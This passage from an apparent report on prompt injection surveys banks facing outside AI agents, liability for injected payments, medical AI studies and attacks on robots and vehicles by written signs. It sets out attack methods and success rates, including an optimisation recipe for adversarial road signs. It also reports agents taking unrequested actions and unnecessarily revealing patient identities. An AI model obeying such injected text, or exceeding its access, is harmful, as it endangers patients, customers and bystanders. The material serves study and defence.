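bunq and Positive Security's bank could repair their assistants because they ran them. A bank has much less control when a customer gives a username and password to an agent from another company, which then logs in and uses the website as the customer would.

On 22 October 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that major US banks were finding AI agents inside customers' accounts. The customer had usually given permission, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Banks had also seen agents phone call centres or apparently take actions their users had not requested. Executives called the situation horrifying. One said the bank struggled to tell agents apart or to know whether the customer had authorised them. Mills explains in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases the customer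 has simply given login details to an agent the bank has not vetted.

Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them, according to Mills's sources. Most of this comes from unnamed sources. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Mills reports no confirmed losses and does not link any of the unexplained actions to prompt injection. An agent can also do something its user never wanted because it misunderstood the request. The bank may see a valid login followed by an odd action whether the cause was prompt injection or a misunderstanding.

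Still, these agents give an attacker more places to plant text than a bank's own assistant does. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a plumber. The agent searches the customer's email for the invoice and also finds an email from a thief, with an instruction to use a new account number for the plumber. If the agent follows it, the agent logs in to the bank and sends the money to the thief. The bank receives the right password and a plausible amount. Any limits the bank has put on what its own assistant reads don't help, because this agent read the injection in the customer's inbox.

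Mills reports that most banks have given agents read-only access or are moving towards it, as they already do for budgeting apps such as Quicken. The bank's server can then refuse a payment no matter what the agent has read. Read-only access does not prevent data theft, though, because an agent that can see a balance, read a stranger's email and send messages has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and the bank controls only the agent's access to the balance.

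Shopping agents raise similar problems even if they never log in to a bank. On 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published principles for these agents. They warned that the technology was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protection (Reuters, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). The banks were worried about agents that ask for card details and type them directly into websites, and about agents that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They proposed requiring disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction.

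The six banks also want a record of what the customer asked for, what authority they gave the agent and what happened before and after the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). If the customer authorised a pair of shoes for up to 100 euros and an injection made the agent send 900 euros to a stranger, anyone could see the mismatch in the record. The record would help less if the agent bought shoes for 95 euros from a fraudulent shop that had planted text on its page. If the agent writes the record, an injection could change it, so other software has to save the customer's words before the agent reads any outside text.

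Blocking outside agents would avoid many of these problems, but customers have reasons to want them. An agent that works across several banks and shops can compare offers that a single bank's assistant would not show. The six banks say that consumers and merchants should be free to choose their AI services and that different systems should work together. Executives told Mills that customers will want these agents and that banks need to find a middle ground. Pizzolato (2026) reports in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that competing fintech and payment companies are already going ahead with the technology without waiting for the banks.

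Banks also have a commercial reason to keep outside agents away. Colliander (2026) observes in *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the US market, that several of the largest banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. bunq's experience shows that a bank's own assistant is not necessarily safe, but the bank can repair it within hours, which it cannot do with another company's agent.

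A ban may also be hard to enforce while banks struggle to tell an agent from a person. Even if the bank offers no official access, a customer can still give the agent a password that lets it make payments. Official access with limited permissions would be safer than sharing a password. It would also suit the customers in NatWest's research on payments by agents, who said they wanted visibility and control.

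### Who pays for an injected payment?

Suppose hidden text on a shopping site makes a customer's agent send 900 euros to a thief, and nobody can recover the money. The customer, the bank or the company that supplied the agent then bears the loss.

Several US banks have tried to settle liability through their terms. Colliander reports that since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo has held customers responsible for what outside AI agents do in their accounts, including mistakes. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that other major US banks have made similar changes, making customers fully liable for incorrect transfers by AI assistants.

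A bank can reasonably argue that only the customer can decide whether to give an agent the password, and that it told the customer not to. The bank never sees the conversation in which the customer gave the agent its task, so it cannot tell whether a payment came from the customer's own foolish instruction or an injected one. If it refunded every such payment, other customers would share the cost.

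The customer can do little to prevent an injection. They cannot test how well an agent resists one, and an attack can succeed even if they do nothing careless. The supplier can train the model to resist injections and restrict its tools. The bank can limit payments to new recipients or ask for confirmation, but confirmation only helps if the agent cannot provide it. An agent that can read the customer's messages might be able to read the bank's security code and confirm the payment itself.

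PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a banking conference in November where an enforcement lawyer from New York argued that AI suppliers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This rule fits prompt injection well, because the customer in the example never asked the agent to pay the thief. Applying it would require proof of what the customer did ask, which is one reason the banks' proposed record matters. Without that record, the supplier could blame a vague request, and the customer might have only a bank statement as evidence.

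The panel also noted that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, so whether a customer can recover an injected payment might depend on which card the agent used. An attacker who knows this could plant an instruction to use the payment method that makes the payment hardest to reverse.

Terms about outside agents do not settle what happens when the bank's own assistant is at fault. If text in a payment reference makes that assistant send money, the customer has not given anyone a password. The bunq attack would be harder to judge, because the customer might type their login details into a criminal's page. In an ordinary phishing case, a bank can argue that the customer should have noticed the warning signs, but that argument is much weaker if the false request came from the bank's assistant, inside the bank's app.

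Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of existing consumer protection law and lead to litigation. In December 2026, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly making customers bear losses caused by AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at online retailers, calls liability unresolved in Britain too. Most of the retailers were preparing for customers' agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

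## What can injected text do to medical AI?

A patient who gets bad medical advice because of a prompt injection may never find out, since the illness could have got worse anyway. A bank customer, by contrast, will probably see on a statement that an injection has caused a payment they didn't intend. The risk to patients depends largely on whether someone who can recognize bad advice sees the output before it affects their care.

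| Use | Where hostile text could enter | Who could stop a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to patients | The patient's message, if malicious software changes it; a web page or document the system retrieves | Often only the patient |
| Reading images and video | A scan from an outside clinic; the link between the camera and the model | A doctor who can look at the same picture |
| Agents in patient records | Referral letters, notes copied from elsewhere, uploaded forms, retrieved guidelines | The clinician who signs the report or order, if the system requires a signature |

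### Advice to patients

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 scenarios, each with a treatment the attacker wanted the model to recommend. The treatments ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

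Each conversation had six turns. In the third, the patient asked for treatment, and the researchers' code added hidden text to the patient's message. In some scenarios, this text used details of the patient's condition to make the treatment seem reasonable. In the most dangerous ones, it cited invented studies or guidelines. The team ran each scenario three times per model with the injection and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations.

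The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection, and in four of the 108 without one. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave it in every conversation with an injection. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36, and refused in all three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide. More than four in ten of the successful injections led the models to recommend red ginseng, which is less alarming than thalidomide, although two of the ginseng scenarios involved cancer or bleeding.

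At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe recommendation persisted in 75 of 108 conversations. The injection does not explain all of these, because in the opioid scenarios the models gave inappropriate advice at this stage in 10 of 36 conversations without an injection, compared with 18 of 36 with one.

The team then tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, with five conversations each. This time the code put the hidden text before the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide all five times and Claude Sonnet 4.5 four times. None did without the injection. Five conversations are too few to give a reliable rate. An injection that works 70 per cent of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in six. All six models date from 2024 or 2025.

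In both experiments, the attacker can change what the patient sends, for example through a malicious browser extension. Without manipulating the LLM at all, that extension could rewrite the answer on the patient's screen, or show a false login page and steal the patient's password. A manipulated LLM can also answer follow-up questions, such as whether the drug is safe in pregnancy, with reassuring replies that fit everything the patient has said so far, but the extension could get such replies by sending the questions to a different LLM. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of how readily these models accepted false medical authority than of how someone would attack a patient.

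### False guidelines and newer models

An attacker who cannot tamper with the browser might still plant a false guideline where the model will retrieve it. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) is a benchmark that includes 582 cases with a planted document. It scores each answer from 0 to 4 for potential harm, because a model can follow an injection without endangering anyone. Across 13 models, failures caused by planted documents were more often moderate than failures caused by instructions in the user's question. The benchmark starts with the false document already in the model's input, so it does not measure how often an attacker could get it there.

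*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest retest on models released in 2026. It tested models on multiple-choice medical questions with one added false sentence that supported a wrong answer. Across 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mean accuracy fell from 71.1 to 38.0 per cent. Medical knowledge alone gave little protection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, answered 83.5 per cent of the original questions correctly, but changed 65.0 per cent of those answers to wrong ones when the false sentence was added. GPT-5.4, at its medium setting, answered 81.3 per cent correctly, but changed only 36.1 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones.

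The added sentences made false claims but gave no instructions, so strictly they were false evidence rather than prompt injection. The effect on a patient could be the same, though, and a filter that looks for instructions would miss them. The most effective sentences cited a guideline or hospital document as their authority, and changed 69.5 per cent of correct answers.

These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. When the prompt contained a true statement supporting the right answer as well as false ones supporting all the wrong answers, mean accuracy was 70.5 per cent, almost the same as with no added text. A system that retrieves several sound documents along with a planted one might do similarly well. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the questions agreed that the original answer was still correct in only 84.3 per cent of cases, so some apparent failures may have been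 reasonable responses to the added text.

Developers cannot solve this by training models to ignore added text, because some of it is useful. In a further test that included GPT-5.4, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that false cues cut accuracy well below normal, while true cues raised every model's accuracy above 88 per cent. A hospital also wants its assistant to follow a new guideline that contradicts what the model learned in training. The wording of a guideline cannot show whether the hospital approved it, so the assistant needs another way to check.

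### A chatbot and a prescription service

In January 2026, the security company Mindgard tested the telehealth company Doctronic's public chatbot with false guidance. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) reports that the testers first got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and its knowledge cutoff date, June 2024. They then gave it guidance from a made-up medical authority, supposedly issued after that date. The chatbot accepted the guidance and tripled the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid. It also reclassified methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026).

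This was direct injection, and the testers misled the chatbot only in their own sessions. It drew attention because Utah had just begun letting another Doctronic system renew some prescriptions without a doctor's sign-off. State and federal laws do not normally allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

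Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told MedCity News that the Utah system is structured differently and can renew only drugs the patient already takes, from a list of 190, without changing the dose. The list excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin. The system also checks outside clinical databases and passes unusual cases to a physician. If ordinary code enforces these limits, the system cannot issue a prescription for a tripled dose even if the model recommends one.

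Mindgard did not test the Utah system, and its founder, Peter Garraghan, said it could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. Both companies have an interest in the argument because Mindgard sells security testing for AI and Doctronic employs the physicians who review the pilot. Even with all of Pavelle's limits in place, the system has to judge whether a patient should keep taking a drug. An injection that made it overlook a new side effect might cause a harmful renewal without breaking any of those limits. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wanted the pilot halted.

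### Scans and surgical video

A doctor can check a scan that an AI has read, but may miss instructions hidden in it. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They added an instruction to report the organ as healthy, either in the prompt or in an image, sometimes in lettering too small or faint for a person to notice easily. They ran 594 attacks on four models. The share of cancers missed rose from 22 to 89 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 57 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team notes that hospitals often receive scans from outside clinics, on discs or through servers with varying protection.

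Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) extended this work to video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They tested four models on eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding, a polyp or a sponge inside the abdomen, using 100 short clips from operations and colonoscopies. In the text attack, they added a false statement to the question. In the on-screen attack, they put a false result in the corner of the video, in a box that imitated a detection system's status display. The box appeared for the whole clip, the first half or a single frame.

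| Accuracy (per cent) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | o4-mini-high | Qwen 2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80 | 74 | 65 | 70 |
| False text in the question | 45 | 26 | 21 | 21 |
| Box in the first frame only | 71 | 61 | 44 | 39 |
| Box in the last frame only | 73 | 57 | 39 | 59 |
| Box in the first half | 54 | 29 | 30 | 26 |
| Box throughout | 50 | 22 | 24 | 16 |

At the usual frame rate, a single frame lasts a twenty-fifth of a second, so people in the operating room could easily miss it. It still lowered o4-mini-high's score by more than 20 percentage points.

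The team tested bleeding in more detail with ten clips that showed it and ten that did not. In every clip, the box stayed on screen throughout and contradicted the video.

| Model | Accuracy on bleeding, before and after a false "none" | Accuracy on no bleeding, before and after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 → 77 | 90 → 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 → 57 | 73 → 20 |
| o4-mini-high | 80 → 50 | 97 → 50 |
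| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100 → 42 | 70 → 3 |

So the false text could make a model miss real bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. One weakness of the main test is that every clip in its detection tasks contained the thing the model had to find, so a model inclined to answer "yes" would score well before the attack. The smaller test included clips without bleeding. Qwen found all the bleeding in that test, but also reported bleeding in 30 per cent of cases where there was none.

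Zhang and colleagues also disguised the text as a routine equipment readout. This misled o4-mini-high as often as the obvious box did, but had much less effect on the two Gemini models. Asking the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before answering raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42 to 67 per cent, but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50 to 37 per cent.

The attacker in this study has broken into the connection between the endoscope's equipment and the model. They could also cut the connection or send the surgical team a false answer without involving the model. If the same connection feeds the surgeon's screen, interfering with the picture would be far more dangerous than misleading an assistant. The model makes the attack easier because the attacker can add a line of text instead of producing convincing fake footage. Someone with less access, such as an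 employee of the outside clinic that made a scan, can also insert text.

A surgeon watching the same video would normally notice heavy bleeding whatever the assistant reported. A small polyp is easier to miss, and doctors would use the assistant partly to find what they had overlooked. Zhang and colleagues say there is little evidence on how common such attacks are, and that the models they tested are not approved for clinical use. They ran the tests in February 2026, but the models were from 2024 and 2025.

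The models in these image and video studies only answered questions. None of them directed a surgical or other medical robot, so their loss of accuracy does not show how often a robot would move dangerously. With a robot, a surgeon would have to catch a false answer before the instrument moved, and might have very little time.

### Agents in patient records

*PhysicianBench* (2026), a test environment for agents that work in patient records, includes tools for reading notes, test results and medication orders. Other tools create new orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients.

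Hospitals already use LLMs to search patient records. The requests reported in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) include summarising a patient's history before surgery and filling in an uploaded form. One user told the system to rely only on notes by physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. Software that selected notes by author would keep out most text from strangers, but a request in the prompt cannot guarantee that the text is kept out.

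In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested an application that writes medical reports from patient records. The tests used synthetic patients and five models, most of them small. The attacks came through free-text fields about the patient's visit, records retrieved from a library of X-rays, and the user's browser. In the original design, one agent had every tool, and all users shared a single conversation with it. An injection in one user's request could therefore retrieve another patient's report.

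Kearns then divided the work between several agents, gave each only the data and tools it needed, and had ordinary code block all other tools. The new design also built the prompts on the server, which closed the browser route. For the other two routes, the attack success rate depended on what the attacker wanted:

| Attacker's goal | Original design (per cent) | New design (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
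| Change the reported Covid-19 diagnosis | 58.8 | 40.0 |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 12.9 | 4.3 |
| Misuse a tool | 28.0 | 0 |
| Replace the report's content | 40.0 | 0 |

No attack on the new design revealed a patient's record, but the models themselves had not become much harder to fool. In six of the seven tool attacks that the new design stopped, the model still tried to call the tool, and the code blocked the call.

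Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the diagnosis. When the injection was in a free-text field, the success rate for changing the diagnosis fell only slightly, from 76.7 to 73.3 per cent. The agent has to read clinicians' notes on the visit and report a diagnosis, so restricting its access can't remove either step. Kearns concludes that something other than the LLM needs to verify the clinical result.

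Having several AI agents check each other does not necessarily protect against injected text. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested systems in which several agents discuss a case before deciding. They inserted into the record one passage that argued for a wrong answer. With Llama 3.3, the attack changed 52.2 per cent of a single model's correct answers to the attacker's choice, but 60.9 per cent of a team's. A different team design using Qwen 3.8 did somewhat better than that model alone (21.7 against 28.7 per cent). Discussion can correct a mistake made by one agent, but in these tests every agent had read the same false passage.

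Existing defences caught most of the passages that gave the model an instruction. They often missed a note claiming that a team of specialists had agreed on the wrong answer, because doctors routinely write notes about what specialists have agreed. But the researchers also took cases where the model had followed the false passage and asked it to compare that passage with the patient's symptoms and test results. The model rejected the passage in 84 to 89 per cent of these cases.

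They turned this into a defence. One model separates the findings in the record from the judgements, another checks each judgement against the findings, and the system decides again without the judgements that fail. This cut the attack success rate on exam questions to between 4 and 7 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean records. The method depends on the findings being genuine, so a forged blood result would be harder to catch than a forged opinion.

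Both studies begin with the hostile text already in the system. Someone with a staff account could put it there, but that person could also enter a false diagnosis directly. The LLM lets them do more, because text in one field can change a report's conclusion or start a tool that the writer has no permission to use. The LLM makes a bigger difference for outsiders, who cannot edit a record but can send the hospital a letter or a form. Neither study measured how often text from such a letter would reach an agent's prompt.

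A clinician who reviews an agent's answer may not see what the agent did to produce it. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave agents clinical questions that did not require the patient's identity, along with a tool that would reveal it. Three of the five models sometimes used the tool even under the strictest written policy, when the user overrode the policy or falsely claimed approval. In 48 to 93 per cent of these cases, depending on the model, the identifying details did not appear in the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 never used the tool unnecessarily, and GPT-5.5 did so only under the two weakest of the four policies. The pressure came from the user's messages, and the researchers did not test whether a false claim of approval in a patient's record would also work.

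An answer can also look normal when something is missing. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid text in discharge letters and medical images that made older open models leave out diagnoses and write something reassuring instead. Two physicians judged the answers and flagged almost none of them. A doctor who compared a summary with the original letter would be more likely to notice an omission, but would lose much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

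## Can written or spoken text misdirect a car or a robot?

In experiments, researchers have used signs to send a simulated drone to the wrong roof and to make the model driving a small robot car order it towards an obstacle. A machine may act on a false sign before anyone has time to check it, whereas a doctor can compare an AI's summary with the original letter. The effect of a sign's words depends on what the developer has put between the camera and the motors.

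### From a sign to a movement

In one design, a vision-language model (VLM) acts as a planner. Software sends it a camera picture and a fixed question, such as what the vehicle should do next, and the model answers in words. Ordinary code extracts the action from the answer and passes it to a conventional controller, which works out the steering and motor commands. A sentence on a sign in the picture can change the model's answer. The controller receives only the resulting action, such as "proceed", with nothing to indicate that it came from a sign.

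A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and directly outputs the robot's next few movements. It doesn't write a command first, so there is no written plan for a person or a program to check. The robot carries out some of the movements, takes a new picture and runs the model again with the same instruction.

Some robots combine the two. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new VLA, its most capable according to *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in order for assembly, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. The VLA moved the arms and hands, while a separate reasoning model kept track of the workflow. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind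 demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* describes the same division in the version released in July. The Mercedes-Benz trial was a proof of concept, and Google has not disclosed its length or the number of attempts.

Google also published a robot safety test made up of hundreds of prompts disguised as normal requests. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier robotics model. These prompts are jailbreaks, so the score is weak evidence of how a robot would treat a note a stranger left among the parts.

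Many driving functions contain no language model. Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car ahead, lane-keeping looks for lane markings, and a simple sign recogniser chooses from a fixed list of road signs. These systems cannot follow a command written on a poster, because no part of them interprets sentences. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) note in *CHAI* that attacks with written commands became possible only when developers added vision-language models (VLMs). Attackers can fool the older systems in other ways, for example with patterns on the road that mislead lane detection.

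### A sign on a roof or beside the road

The attacker in CHAI (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI") can only show the vehicle's camera a sign, and cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software. The attacker knows the vehicle's task and the developer's prompt, and can practise on the same model beforehand, seeing its answers but not its inner workings. Burbano and colleagues argue that developers often disclose such prompts in documentation or leak them by accident.

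Whether a sign misdirects a model can depend on its appearance as well as its wording. In one test, GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go, but drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the same word. They therefore searched for the wording and appearance together.

First, a second LLM proposes short phrases. Software pastes each phrase onto several photographs in high-contrast colours, puts them to the target model and tells the LLM which phrases worked, so that its next proposals improve. This produces a list of about ten phrases. An optimiser then chooses a phrase together with the colours of the letters and background. It looks for the sign s that maximises

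Σ 1[f(p, Iᵢ + s) = t]

Here f is the target model, p is the developer's prompt, Iᵢ + s is the i-th photograph with the sign added, and t is the answer the attacker wants. Each term is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the photographs on which the sign works. The optimiser first tests combinations chosen uniformly at random, then samples more often from those that resemble the best ones. The paper also describes font, size and position as part of the attack, but these experiments optimised only the wording and colours.

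Designing a sign with several photographs helps because the attacker cannot know exactly where the camera will be. For the drone, signs designed for a single photograph worked 84 per cent of the time on that photograph and 48 per cent on new ones. A sign designed for many photographs worked 73 per cent of the time on those photographs and 71 per cent on new ones.

The team tested three tasks. In the first, a drone had to make an emergency landing on whichever of two roofs was empty, and the attacker put a sign on the crowded one. The second used DriveLM, a research system that prompts a VLM with a series of questions about photographs taken around a car and then chooses an action. In one scene, the car was waiting at a crossing, and the sign was meant to make it drive into the pedestrians. In the third, a police drone was looking for a particular patrol car, and the attacker put the police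 department's name on a different car. This sign was false evidence rather than an instruction, like the false guidelines in the medical tests.

On the photographs used to design the signs, the attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time for landing, 81.8 per cent for driving and 92.0 per cent for tracking. The table gives the rates on new photographs, with InternVL, a smaller open model, for comparison.

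| Attacker's answer chosen (per cent) | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Tracking | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points in the driving task. The sources also disagree about some of the figures. For tracking, the paper's introduction gives up to 95.5 per cent, but its detailed results reach only 92.5 per cent and its conclusion gives 93 per cent. UC Santa Cruz's own account, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, repeats the 95.5 per cent figure and gives 68.1 per cent for landing.

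Wording mattered more than colour, but colour also strongly affected how often the attack worked. For landing with GPT-4o, a well-chosen phrase succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time in plain colours and 72.8 per cent in optimised colours. A poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours succeeded only 6.3 per cent of the time. According to UC Santa Cruz, the researchers do not yet fully understand why colour has this effect. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand the instructions.

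The team then printed signs for a small robot car in a university building. A second robot blocked its path, so the right command was to stop. GPT-4o ordered the car forward 87.8 per cent of the time with the sign on the second robot, 92.5 per cent with the sign to one side, and 4.3 per cent with no sign. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 54.3, 42.1 and 17.4 per cent. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe. The paper defines a successful attack as a collision but describes evaluating the models on photographs taken from the robot's position, so the percentages are best read as the share of wrong commands.

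These experiments show that a VLM can recognise a danger and still follow a sign instead, but the figures do not give a success rate for any commercial car. In the DriveLM test, two general-purpose models, both now old, chose one action from photographs of real streets, and no car moved. A car on the road would take many more pictures as it approached the sign, and it might have a separate emergency brake that reacted to an obstacle whatever the planner decided.

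A developer could make a vehicle ignore all writing, but then it would also ignore a road worker holding up a sign. The vehicle could instead accept instructions only from people it can identify, but Burbano and colleagues point out that this works much better for a smart speaker in a home than for a vehicle on a public street. They conclude that a vehicle must judge whether an instruction makes sense in its physical situation. GPT-4o made this judgment incorrectly in the corridor, even though it had the information it needed.

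### Noticing a note and obeying it

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a model attends to a note from whether it then follows it, two steps that a single success rate combines. The researchers set up a robot arm above a table with plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets. The model had to choose a piece of fruit and put it in the blue basket. A printed note on the table was meant to make it do something else.

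The team wrote 20 hostile notes and one harmless greeting. They combined each with three arrangements of the table, three phrasings of the operator's command and three models. This made 567 different combinations, and they ran each one ten times, for 5,670 trials. The ten repeats were far from independent, because the team set the models to give the most predictable answers they could. Each trial used a still photograph taken from above. The model returned a plan and a short explanation, but the arm never carried out the plan.

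The greeting never caused the errors the attacks aimed for. The hostile notes succeeded at these rates:

| Model | Attack succeeded (per cent) | Explanation mentioned the note (per cent) | Model obeyed a note it mentioned (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0 | 35.1 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0 | 24.2 | 20.7 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the first. GPT-4o mentioned the note in only about a third of trials, but it usually obeyed the notes it mentioned. Gemini mentioned notes more often but rejected a larger share of them, so the two models had similar attack success rates. In 99.9 per cent of successful attacks, the model's explanation referred to the note. However, the team identified these references by searching for keywords in the explanations, which would miss any case where a model read a note and rejected it without mentioning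 it.

Notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as one marking a basket as the usual place for fruit, never worked. Notes presented as operator instructions, system updates or safety rules worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the command.

Attacks on Gemini succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time when the operator's command to the robot spelled out the whole sorting rule, compared with 21.3 per cent when it only named the basket. Notes that proposed a different sorting rule worked only when the operator had stated a rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the attacker something to overwrite.

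The team tried three simple defences against the same notes:

| Defence | GPT-4o (per cent) | Gemini (per cent) | Qwen (per cent) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 | – |
| A warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0 | The robot may ignore useful signs |
| A second call to the same model to check the plan | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0 | Extra time and computing for each plan |
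| Covering all detected text before the model sees the picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | The robot cannot read any label |

The warning stopped nearly all attacks on Gemini, although a similar warning had failed to protect GPT-3 in 2022. GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time when the operator spelled out the sorting rule. None of the defences made the robot worse at ordinary sorting, but that task didn't require reading. A robot that fetches medicines or finds goods on a warehouse shelf needs to read labels, so covering them could cause the kind of mistake the defence is meant to prevent.

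An attacker who knew about these defences could also write notes designed to evade them. The third defence, for example, depends on software that finds text in a picture, so an attacker could look for lettering that the software misses but the model can still read. The team did not test such adaptive attacks.

### From a wrong plan to a wrong action

The sorting study stopped at the plan, which a robot cannot always carry out. The object must exist, the arm must be able to reach it, and the steps must be in a workable order. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured planning and execution separately in three simulated environments. Their attacker changes the text that describes the surroundings to the planner, such as where an object is, and leaves the user's instruction alone. They found a clear gap between misleading the planner and getting the result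 the attacker wanted. Their method improved on earlier attacks by up to 89.32 per cent in planning and up to 43.69 per cent in execution, but these figures are not success rates.

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested attacks in a simulated kitchen. When the model tried to do what the attacker wanted, the simulator nearly always carried it out. The first goal was to break a mug and an egg. A single robot completed 65 per cent of this goal on average when a notice claimed that both were contaminated, and 35 per cent when it was given an order with no reason.

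A longer task was harder to inject. The second goal had four steps: pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door. When the attacker presented the injected text as something the robot had seen, the average completion rate fell from 63 per cent for the first goal to 15 per cent for the second. The rate stayed higher when the attacker altered the task itself, because the part of the system that plans ahead also received the injection.

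The team's main experiments used two or three robots that shared one planner, a model that read every robot's observations and chose all their actions in a single call. They called the first robot Alice and the second Bob. When they planted the contamination notice only in Alice's observations, Bob took part in breaking things in all five runs. Alice mostly kept putting food in the fridge, so someone watching would suspect that Bob's observations had been tampered with, not Alice's. When they planted the notice only in Bob's observations, Alice never joined in.

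Nagaraja and colleagues explain this by the order of the prompt, arguing that the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it reaches Bob's notice. That explanation cannot be right as it stands, because a model receives the whole prompt before it writes any of its answer. The order might still matter if, for example, the model tends to give extra jobs to robots later in the list. The pattern was similar with three robots: an injection in the first robot's observations affected each of the others in three of five runs, while one in the last robot's observations affected neither of the others.

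Giving each robot its own call to the model stopped the ordinary notice from spreading, although the robot that had read it still obeyed. The robots still shared a memory, and a more elaborate notice got into it every time. This notice presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food Bob was carrying, and it led Bob to break the egg in one run out of five.

In 13 of the 30 multi-robot runs with an injection, the robots completed both their own task and the attacker's. Checking only that they had finished their own task would have missed these attacks. The evidence comes from only one small model, GPT-4o-mini, in one virtual kitchen, mostly with five runs per condition. The researchers inserted the notices directly into the robots' observations as text, so the robots did not have to read them through a camera.

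### Speech and sensor readings

A robot with a microphone can pick up a spoken injection, which software transcribes and adds to the prompt like any other text. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested spoken injections, written labels and false sensor readings on a simulated wheeled robot that ran ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. The robot was supposed to go to zone A, and the attacker wanted it in zone B.

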